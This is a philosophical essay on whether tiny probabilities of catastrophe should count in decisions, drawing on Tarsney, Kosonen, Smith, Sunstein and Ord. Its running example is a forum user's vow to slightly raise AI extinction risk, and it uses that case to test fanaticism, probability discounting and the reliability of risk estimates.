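The definitions so far compare a small risk with complete safety, a choice that people rarely have. In Tarsney's example of voting, a candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Someone who tries to prevent extinction is in the same position, since extinction might not happen without their help and might still happen with it. Tarsney thinks that people who object to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny probability will object just as much when they get only a tiny change in probability.

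Anti-fanatics therefore need a more general rule. They must hold that some harm is so serious, and some increase in probability so small, that one should always accept the increase to prevent the harm when it is otherwise certain. The rule must apply whatever outcome becomes more likely, and however likely that outcome already was.

Tarsney proves that the general rule conflicts with three modest principles. *Acyclicity* forbids preferences that run in a circle. *Minimal dominance* requires preferring the better of two guaranteed outcomes. The third principle is that any outcome could be made worse.

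A lottery with three equally likely numbers is enough to show the circle. Suppose an anti-fanatic would always accept a one-in-three shift towards something worse to prevent one certain death. Nobody would set the threshold that high, but using a high one keeps the example short.

| | Deaths if 1 comes up | Deaths if 2 comes up | Deaths if 3 comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After one change | 5 | 2 | 2 |
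| After two changes | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| After three changes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change saves one person whatever number comes up, but adds three deaths to one of the three numbers, a different one each time. The anti-fanatic approves of every change because it prevents a certain death in exchange for a one-in-three chance of three deaths. After three changes, the situation is the same as at the start, even though the anti-fanatic preferred each situation to the one before.

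If the threshold is one in a million, the lottery needs a million numbers and a million changes. The other two principles rule out the reply that some outcome is already so bad that further deaths can't make it worse. It is odd to approve of a million changes in a row that together change nothing, even though an anti-fanatic could accept this circle because nobody will ever be led through a million steps of it.

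Bounded utility avoids the circle, and so, as Tarsney points out, it cannot satisfy the general rule. Suppose again that the limit is a million nuisances, and that humanity already has a 99% chance of a catastrophe close to that limit. A nuisance would add practically nothing to the catastrophe, so it matters only in the remaining 1% of cases, and its expected disutility is about 0.01. Shifting a one-in-a-million probability from safety to catastrophe still has an expected disutility of almost 1, nearly a hundred times that of the nuisance.

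With stronger principles, including that a rational person can rank any two prospects, Tarsney can turn his argument into one for a weak form of fanaticism. He finds those principles more doubtful and concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should become permissivists. On his view, a rational person's preferences may have gaps. Someone faced with the mugger might prefer neither paying nor refusing, without finding the two equally good. If the two were equally good, a one-cent discount would make paying better, but someone with a gap may remain undecided despite the discount.

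Permissivism fits the arguments better than either extreme, since both extremes lead to serious problems. Its weakness is that it gives little guidance in the cases where people most want it.

### Can a fanatic refuse the mugger?

Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that fanatics can keep their money. He compares two requests for his pocket change. A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that both offers have the same expected value. He would walk away from the shifty man but accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would too.

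He suggests that snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our picture of the world, while the spell would force us to abandon that picture. He calls a possibility outlandish if it could come true only on theories we hardly believe, and argues that a rational person may ignore such possibilities. This differs from ignoring everything below some probability, because the snow may be as improbable as the spell. The mugger also can't succeed by raising his offer, since he would eventually have to promise something that no person could deliver.

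Kaczmarek's proposal explains most people's reactions well, but it works only against muggers who rely on magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint. The stranger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it. Suppose a pint costs $10 and extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom's cautious estimate. At $14.2 million per life, the pint is worth buying if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 7 in 10²³. A better reply is that buying the pint might just as easily raise the risk, which is a question about evidence rather than about how to treat small probabilities.

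The vow's steps were emails, a law and a badly designed machine, so it didn't rely on magic either. A reader in 2010 could have called the last step outlandish if they thought superintelligent AI was pure fantasy, but waitingforgodel and Yudkowsky couldn't, because neither of them thought that.

### One in a million is not very small

More than eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to more than 8,000 expected deaths. Both the population and the probability are less extreme than many of the numbers used in this debate.

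| Case | Probability | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The vow, with today's population | 1 in a million | 8 billion lives |
| Bostrom's mugging | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1,000 quadrillion happy days |
| The devil's last ticket | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life |
| Wilkinson's research, at its least likely | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | Infinitely many lives |

The vow's probability is ten billion times that of Bostrom's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that people misuse the term for any case with high stakes, even when the probability isn't tiny. It compares the usual arguments for reducing existential risk to the case for voting in an election.

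LessWrong readers argued about such a probability around the time of the vow, in a discussion called *A Thought on Pascal’s Mugging*. One of them wrote that a one-in-a-million risk that a particle collider would destroy the world was equivalent to killing 6,000 people. Another thought this showed that the calculation was absurd, because if someone switched the machine on and counted the dead, there would be none.

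The first replied with an "inverse lottery" of ten million tickets. Everyone who takes a ticket gets a dollar, but whoever holds the drawn ticket must pay $15 million. Almost everyone can truthfully say that they got a free dollar and nothing bad happened. But the expected payment on each ticket is $1.50, so even with the free dollar, the expected loss is 50 cents. The ticket is therefore a bad deal, although the chance of losing is only a tenth of the chance in the vow.

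The critic also insisted that the true risk from the collider was far below one in a million, which is a separate and better objection. A person can reject fanaticism and refuse the mugger but still turn down the inverse lottery. To dismiss the vow, they would need a reason to think that one in a million is too small to matter, or that a few emails could never have changed the risk by that much.

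## May a small enough probability be ignored?

Researchers have found that people sometimes dismiss a one-in-a-million chance and sometimes dread an outcome so much that its probability hardly affects what they do. Both reactions can occur with risks of the same size, so how people usually react is a poor guide to whether ignoring a small probability is reasonable.

### Seven dollars to avoid a 1% chance of a shock

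The best-known experiment on dread is in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Some people imagined a study that carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined a chance of losing $20. The chance was 1%, 99% or 100%, and people named the most they would pay to avoid the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports the median amounts in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

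| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People overpaid even to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, which is an expected loss of 20 cents, but they offered 18 times as much when the loss was nearly certain. For the shock, they offered less than 50% more to avoid a 99% chance than to avoid a 1% chance. By expected utility, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should pay only about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance.

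When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is, which Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. Hope can have a similar effect. Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred cash to a kiss from their favorite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was small.

Nobody in the shock experiment received a shock, and each person saw only one probability, which is hard to judge without another for comparison. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, obtained a similar result when people were asked instead how much they would have to be paid to accept a shock. The payment they demanded did not vary between a 1% chance and a certainty.

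The evidence about cancer is more mixed. Sunstein asked 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the disease while others read a plain one. With the plain description, the tenfold larger risk raised the average price from $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, the price rose from $133 to $241, a proportionally smaller increase, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, repeated the experiment at Harvard, where the average rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description and only from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one. The groups were small, but the tenfold larger risk did not come close to raising the price tenfold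 in either experiment, even with the plain description.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) compared emotional and unemotional choices made by the same people. Forty students in Basel first said what they would pay to avoid side effects such as fever and insomnia. They then chose between pairs of drugs, for instance one with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. They also chose between the same chances of losing the sums they had named. If those sums captured how bad the side effects were, the two sets of choices should have matched, but the students reversed their preference 46% of the time. A later experiment tracked which information people looked up and found that they gave less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs. These results support the same explanation as the shock experiment, though they do not come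 from a repeat of it.

In *A shocking experiment*, people facing lotteries over painful shocks distorted the probabilities much as people do when making choices about money. So dread probably weakens the influence of probability without removing it.

### Risks that people treat as zero

Sunstein also describes the opposite mistake. In experiments on insurance against unlikely losses, people tend to pay either next to nothing or far more than the expected loss, depending on whether the risk seems worth worrying about. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 1 in 4 million per trip.

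He thinks an individual can sensibly treat a very small risk as zero, because most of us lack the information to judge such risks precisely, but a regulator should judge them more precisely. A risk of 1 in 500,000 comes to 400 expected deaths if 200 million people face it. The vow exposed 6.79 billion people to half that risk each.

Outrage can also outweigh probability in people's judgments of risk. In a study that Sunstein cites, people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements, even when the risk was identical. Outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Anyone who finds the vow outrageous therefore has some reason to distrust their sense of how dangerous it was.

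### Where to put the threshold

*Small-probability discounting*, also called the de minimis principle, means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists three proposed thresholds. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because he thought reasonable people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet gave a similar reason for 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold may vary from person to person within reason.

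| | Threshold | Expected deaths from a risk of that size to everyone alive in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 679,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 46,900 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.0000034 |

The vow's probability of one in a million is below the first two thresholds but two billion times Monton's. So someone who answers Pascal's mugger by discounting very small probabilities may still have to take the vow seriously.

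Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* argues that people who always maximize expected utility would, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door". He concludes that we should ignore very small probabilities whatever the stakes. The philosopher Nicholas Smith had made a weaker claim in 2014. He argued that real decisions never call for infinite precision, so every decision has some probability threshold below which a rational person *may* ignore an outcome but doesn't have to. If that threshold were above one in a million, Yudkowsky could rationally ignore the vow, and someone with the same evidence and values could rationally treat it as 6,790 expected deaths.

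Any particular threshold is hard to justify on principle. Some risk managers base it on the dangers people already accept in everyday life, as Buffon did. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson object that these dangers vary with time and place and that people do not always ignore them. Buffon's daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6% a year, but a man of 56 in Britain now has well under a 1% chance of dying within the year. The same reasoning would give a much lower threshold today, even though the standards of rationality have not changed since the eighteenth century.

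Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different justification, which is that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. One reader of Kosonen's remarks recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. The reader thought that if they hadn't ignored small probabilities, they would have put a lot of effort into not moving. Ignoring the danger was a good habit for that child, but mainly because the child's physics was wrong. This sort of defense doesn't apply to a risk we can measure, such as a one-in-a-million chance in a fair lottery.

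### Splitting a danger until it disappears

Any outcome can be divided into more specific ones, each less probable than the whole. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a homeowner who wants to hang a painting in a house that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of asbestos in its walls. Half of the affected houses contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, and the two are equally harmful. Suppose probabilities below 1 in 15,000 may be ignored. If asbestos counts as one outcome, the owner has to consider it before drilling. If blue and brown count as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the owner may ignore both. The expected utility of drilling is the same either way, because the probabilities of blue and brown asbestos add up to the probability of asbestos.

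Preferring the more detailed description would leave the owner with nothing to calculate from. With enough detail about the dust and plaster, every possible result of drilling, including the harmless ones, has a probability below the threshold.

Kosonen applies the problem to existential risk. Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, which is above all the proposed thresholds. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if the risk is spread evenly, the chance that such a catastrophe begins in any given hour is about 1 in 26 million. A person who treated a catastrophe beginning in each hour as a separate outcome could ignore every one of them under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold. Under Monton's threshold, the person could do the same by using periods shorter than about 47 millionths of a second.

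Perhaps equally good outcomes should count as the same outcome. Kosonen replies that every extra second before a catastrophe might add a little value to the world, so catastrophes at different seconds would still be different outcomes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighboring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count, and only then discounting.

Some merging is necessary. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the largest prize is a million dollars, each result has a probability of about one in a million, but the average prize is about $500,000 and the most one can lose is a dollar. It would be a mistake to turn the game down just because each prize is improbable. But it is hard to say how far the merging should go, because a tiny risk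 of disaster also has similar outcomes it could be merged with. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), which names the view after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, argues that one kind of procedure for telling the cases apart brings fanaticism back.

### Choosing what is never better

Discounting also conflicts with dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two actions that are equally good unless some very unlikely event occurs, in which case the second is worse. A person who ignores the event will judge them equally good. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that such a person would be indifferent between taking a small risk and a much smaller one.

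Kosonen points out that the obvious remedy, letting small probabilities break ties, isn't enough. An example with two machines shows why. Each machine can develop one of two faults, but never both, and each fault has a probability of 6 in 100,000. The table gives the number of people who would die.

| | No fault | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| New machine | 0 | 100 | 101 |

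The old machine has a 12 in 100,000 chance of causing 100 deaths, which is above Buffon's threshold. The new one has a 6 in 100,000 chance of causing 100 deaths and a 6 in 100,000 chance of causing 101, both below the threshold. A person who ignores outcomes below the threshold will therefore consider the new machine perfectly safe and strictly prefer it, although it is never better than the old one and may kill an extra person.

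### Which probability has to be small?

Suppose humanity already faces a 17% risk of extinction and the vow raises it to 17.0001%. Extinction is fairly probable with or without the vow, so under a rule of ignoring only improbable outcomes, the extra 0.0001 percentage points still count in full. To dismiss the vow, one has to ignore the small probability that it will determine whether humanity goes extinct.

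Kosonen calls this kind of rule *state discounting*. It distinguishes three possibilities: a catastrophe happens whatever waitingforgodel does, no catastrophe happens whatever waitingforgodel does, or the emails decide whether one happens. If the third has a probability of only one in a million, the rule allows us to ignore it. Most people probably have this in mind when they say that a few emails could never matter. But the various forms of the rule either violate dominance or lead to circular preferences.

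*Tail discounting* ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extreme ends, which avoids the problems with dominance and with splitting outcomes. A 17% chance of extinction is too large to fit in an end with a total probability of, say, 1 in 100,000, so people who follow this rule still have to count the vow. The rule's main fault is that it exposes them to a money pump. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers one such scheme a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

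### Sorting risks by how much they would need explaining

Martin Smith thinks probability is the wrong test of whether a risk may be ignored. He would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, ignoring the slight risk of a fatal accident. But he would not put a bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, pick a revolver at random and fire it at an innocent person, even if this would cure the same headache at a lower risk of death. Probability discounting treats the two options as equally safe if both risks are below the threshold.

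Smith suggests the difference is that a fatal drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. Firing the loaded chamber would not, because that chamber could come up as easily as any other. Similarly, a bus ride that takes much longer than usual would need a special explanation, but an opponent's lucky poker hand would not. On the measure Smith calls *normic risk*, an outcome's risk is lower the more explanation its occurrence would need, given one's evidence.

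His procedure gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. One may ignore outcomes whose degree is above some threshold, then weigh the rest by their probabilities in the usual way. "Blue or brown asbestos" is true if either color is present, so it needs only as much explanation as the color that needs less. So if the whole danger is normal enough to count, at least one part of it will count too, however finely one divides it.

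On this view, the risk from Psychohistorian's man with eight dice is never negligible, because eight sixes need no more explanation than any other roll. The vow is a less clear case. Its one-in-a-million chance is higher than the dice's, but if a few emails did lead to a law and the law to an unfriendly AI, people would want an explanation for each step. Someone could therefore ignore the vow and still worry about the dice. This fits the common feeling that the dice are a more serious threat, though it means ignoring the larger expected number of deaths.

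Smith raises a problem with risks that accumulate. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a roof, which will collapse if any one fails. Inspectors have tested each support, so a failure would need explaining. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. But a collapse needs no more explanation than the failure of one support, so Smith's procedure may allow a person to move in without considering the risk of collapse. He leaves the problem open. He notes that probability discounting does no better, because one can divide the collapse into outcomes that are each improbable enough to ignore.

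*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* is Smith's reply to three more objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. They repeat the point about dominance, and he answers it by letting ordinary expected utility break ties. In this version, one ignores the same unlikely circumstances for every action, so the problem with the two machines does not arise.

They also object that people could ignore conditions that are cheap to treat, such as Lyme disease, which may cause no symptoms at first. Smith answers that abnormality depends on evidence. A traveler with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a trip, but a bite would make the disease much less surprising, and the traveler might then have to consider it.

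Their last objection is that nobody should ignore the most extreme dangers, such as high levels of radon in building materials. Smith replies that high levels would not need much explanation unless tests had already found the materials safe. He accepts that his theory sometimes allows people to ignore an extreme danger, and he thinks this is right. A shopper choosing between two grocery stores need not consider that one route passes closer to some embassies, where a collision with a diplomat's car might lead to nuclear war. This is persuasive for a shopper who has no particular reason to expect such a collision, but less so for someone who has been warned of a specific danger and can avoid it with almost no trouble.

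### Ten thousand small risks

If each of n independent acts has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that a single act is harmless, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n acts are harmless. When the total chance of harm is small, it is close to n × p.

| Number of acts, each with a one-in-a-million risk | Chance of disaster |
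|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A person who ignores risks below Buffon's threshold could ignore the risk from each of these acts and end up with an almost certain disaster. In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs made a related objection to Nicholas Smith, arguing that Smith's principle must either violate dominance or permit people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

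Waitingforgodel vowed to send a message for every deletion. By the post's estimate, the total added risk would pass Condorcet's threshold at the seventh deletion and Buffon's at the 101st. Each message would add the same risk, so if the total matters once it passes a threshold, it is hard to see why the earlier messages would not matter at all.

The same thing happens when many people each take one small chance. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defense systems, each with a tiny probability of stopping it. Suppose a million systems each have a 1-in-100,000 chance. If all of them fire, they will almost certainly stop the asteroid, but each crew can say that its own shot is too unlikely to matter. State discounting therefore implies that no crew should fire if firing has any downside. A discounter can avoid this by considering what all the crews do together.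 But then people working to prevent extinction can also consider their combined effect, which may be well above the threshold.

### Seat belts and helmets

Many people wear a seat belt on a short drive or a helmet on a short bicycle ride, though the chance that it will save their life on that trip is tiny. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point to these habits as evidence that acting on such a chance isn't fanatical. Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues that it is hard to find a view that dismisses the usual efforts to prevent extinction without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

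The habits are weaker evidence than they look. The law often requires seat belts, and most people who wear them have never considered the odds. In the study Sunstein cites, nearly everyone who saw the odds said they would leave the belt off. But that answer is hard to defend. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a 1-in-4-million risk of death costs $3.55. If a belt prevents half of such deaths, wearing it is worth almost $1.80 per trip, which easily justifies the few seconds it takes.

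A defender of discounting can reply that the risks of separate trips should be considered together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, far above any sensible threshold. On this view, a driver fastens the belt as part of a general commitment to reducing the lifetime risk. The study's figures give the same result, since two trips a day for 55 years is about 40,000 trips, and a 1 in 4 million risk on each adds up to about 1%. Wearing a seat belt would then be no evidence about whether to make sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

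This explains why people form the habit, but not why someone with few trips left should wear a belt. Suppose a woman of 90 is taking a taxi to move in with her daughter and expects never to travel by road again. The risks she has already survived cannot hurt her now, so the only risk she can still reduce is this trip's 1 in 4 million. If lifetime risk were the only reason to wear a belt, she could leave hers off. Most people would still tell her to put it on, and doing so has the higher expected utility, because the belt protects her as much on this trip as on any earlier one.

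It is also not obvious why the group should be one person's lifetime. One could group the taxi ride with every other ride in the country that day, which would make the total risk large again. One could also group the vow with the other 100 messages that would take it past Buffon's threshold, or with everything else people do that makes extinction more likely. Anyone who wants to ignore the vow has to explain why it should be judged on its own when a short drive is not.

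## How could anyone know how far an act moves the odds?

The case against the vow depends heavily on the 0.0001% figure, which nobody had measured. Waitingforgodel picked it to cancel Yudkowsky's motive for censoring, and then had to find an act that would produce it. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* contains no calculation showing that a few emails would raise the risk by one in a million. A reader who put the effect at 10⁻¹⁵ or less, at least a billion times smaller, gave no calculation either.

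### Testing the two guesses

That reader did argue against the higher figure, on the grounds that humanity would be doomed if one person in six thousand, or about 1.1 million people, did the same. The correct chance of doom in that case is 68%, which is lower than the reader thought but still far too high to believe. Many more than a million people write to politicians and commentators every year, and it would be astonishing if that many letters would probably end the human race.

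But the argument assumes that every message has as much effect as the first. A politician who has already read 10,000 emails about a law will hardly notice another, and other people write to support the other side. Someone could consistently believe that the first few emails raise the risk by one in a million and that a million more would add little. So the argument makes the figure implausible but doesn't refute it.

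A more informative approach is to trace the steps waitingforgodel had in mind, from the emails to a law and from the law to an unfriendly AI. Suppose the law would add ten percentage points to the risk of extinction, an enormous effect for one law. For the emails to add one in a million to that risk, they must raise the law's chance of passing by 1 in 100,000. If the law would add only a tenth of a point, they must raise its chance of passing by 1 in 1,000.

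Elections give some idea of how large these probabilities are. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, quotes an estimate by Rob Wiblin that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result. The election will happen anyway, and the two sides are often nearly level. A few emails about an obscure law should achieve much less than a volunteer, so waitingforgodel's figure is almost certainly far too high.

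The lower guess looks odd too. If the law would add ten points, an effect of 10⁻¹⁵ means the emails raise its chance of passing by only 10⁻¹⁴. If 300 million Americans sent the same emails, and each person's had the same effect, the law's chance would rise by three in a million. Politicians would surely respond more than that to a request from the whole country. The first few emails might do less than the average, and the law might matter much less to AI than waitingforgodel thought, so 10⁻¹⁵ is not impossible. The true effect is probably between the two guesses, which are many powers of ten apart.

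### A verdict that can change

At 10⁻¹⁵, the expected number of deaths falls from 6,790 to about 0.000007. That is seven micromorts across all of humanity, or about the average American's risk of dying on the roads in three weeks. At the American price, this risk is valued at $96, so it is still worse than losing a $10 comment. At a price 99% lower, it is valued at 96 cents, so losing the comment is worse.

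Counting future people could reverse the result again. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ still means an expected loss of ten lives. So with the lower figure, unlike the higher one, the answer may depend on whether future people count.

Someone who wants to excuse the vow also has to be extremely confident in the lower figure. If waitingforgodel's figure has even a 1% chance of being correct, the expected number of deaths is about 68 (1% of 6,790), since the lower figure adds practically nothing. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the higher figure is correct adds as many expected deaths as the entire lower estimate.

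### Which way does the effect go?

All these estimates assume that the emails would raise the risk, but the emails might lower it. A campaign for a bad law about AI could make politicians take the subject seriously and pass a better one, or the bad law could slow down everyone developing AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the emails raise the risk by some amount and a 40% chance that they lower it by the same amount. The expected increase is a fifth of that amount. If the chances are 50.5% and 49.5%, it is a hundredth. Doubt about the direction can therefore greatly shrink an estimate, even for someone who thinks that emails have a large effect.

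In some cases the two directions cancel completely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers the objection that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil, so a sufficiently cautious person could never do anything. It replies that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses balance. For the vow, some of the effect should cancel, but probably not all of it, because there was at least an explanation of how the emails would do harm, and waitingforgodel had picked the law because it seemed harmful.

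People who try to reduce the risk have the same problem. In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that the obvious way to work on the dangers of AI was to do more AI research, which might bring the disaster closer. Carey answered that people could also forecast the technology or talk to politicians, and that it would be odd if all of these approaches made things worse. This is a good reason to think that some approach would help, but it gives less support to any particular project.

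### When the argument is less reliable than its conclusion

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and his coauthors point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The chance we care about is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

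Suppose the report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about one in a billion, but its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. That is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. One study estimated that if all biomedical journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Physicists make such errors even when they know lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

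Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to particle colliders, mainly the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. They begin with an older machine, RHIC, whose safety report relied on an analysis of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and the analysis used this fact to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis was meant to measure.

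The collider had been running for five years when Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a gap in the argument. Earth's survival is poor evidence that such collisions are safe, because if they had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, but nobody could have known beforehand that the result would be reassuring.

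The physicists who assessed the LHC had a better method. They gave three arguments for its safety, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. The first was that any microscopic black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged ones are harmless. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

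Ord and colleagues still thought this was not enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no grounds for a figure that low. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists, was far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, survivors would observe this whether the risk had been high or low.

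Small probabilities can still be reliable. Lottery companies, for example, can calculate odds of one in many millions because every ticket is equally likely to win. Ord and his coauthors apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is correct, the remaining 10% chance that the argument is right raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

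The same argument does not carry over directly to the guess of 10⁻¹⁵, because the estimate for the colliders is a probability, while the guess about the vow is a change in probability. A probability cannot be less than zero, so when an estimate is almost zero, nearly any mistake means that the true figure is higher. A change in probability can be negative, so if the guess is badly wrong, the emails might raise the risk much more than the reader thought, or they might lower it. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the guess is wrong and that the emails raise the risk by one in a billion. The expected change is then about 10⁻¹², and its cost is about $96,000 instead of $96. But if the emails are just as likely to lower the risk by one in a billion, the two possibilities cancel and the original guess stands. The chance of a mistake therefore makes the vow look worse only to someone who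 has a reason to think that the guess is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Adding zeroes

Matthews also objected to the argument that even a minute chance of preventing extinction justified a donation. He wrote that giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded, might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, the first reduction would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation and the second practically none, and he doubted that anyone could tell which figure was right.

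Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that nobody should use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado sucks him out of the laboratory and a meteorite hits him in midair. Terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper that blows over his body reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working must therefore think this story is ten times as likely as the donation working. He objected that people add zeroes until the calculation agrees with what they already felt.

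Being unable to choose between the two numbers also doesn't help Matthews much, because if each has a 50% chance of being right, their average is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, half the larger one. Carey thought that Matthews's other doubts, such as whether human-level AI is possible at all, were reasons for a middling probability, not a tiny one. That is a fair point about AI, but it is little help in estimating what one $1,000 donation would achieve.

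Alexander's story is a good test of the chance that a donation prevents a catastrophe. It is a weaker test of the donation's net effect, which is that chance minus the chance that the donation causes one. That difference can be arbitrarily close to zero even when both probabilities are ordinary. But there would have to be a reason for them to match so closely, as there is for the pencil, and Matthews gave none.

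### A total that never settles

If unlikely possibilities can dominate an estimate, it is hard to know when to stop looking for more of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Possible result of the emails | Probability | Lives gained or lost | Expected lives so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.79 billion lost | −0.000007 |
| A better law, which lets humanity survive and settle other planets | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁴ gained | +10,000 |
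| The settlers start a war that destroys far larger alien civilizations | 10⁻²⁶ | 10³⁴ lost | −100 million |

Each result is much less likely than the one above it but outweighs everything above it. If the list continues like this, the running total will keep switching between good and bad. Ignoring every result below some probability gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on which result happens to lie just above the cutoff.

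Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the options in real decisions may have no expected value. He starts from the *Pasadena game*, in which alternating good and bad prizes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in this order, these numbers approach a total of about 0.69, but adding them in a different order can give any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes some chance of playing it.

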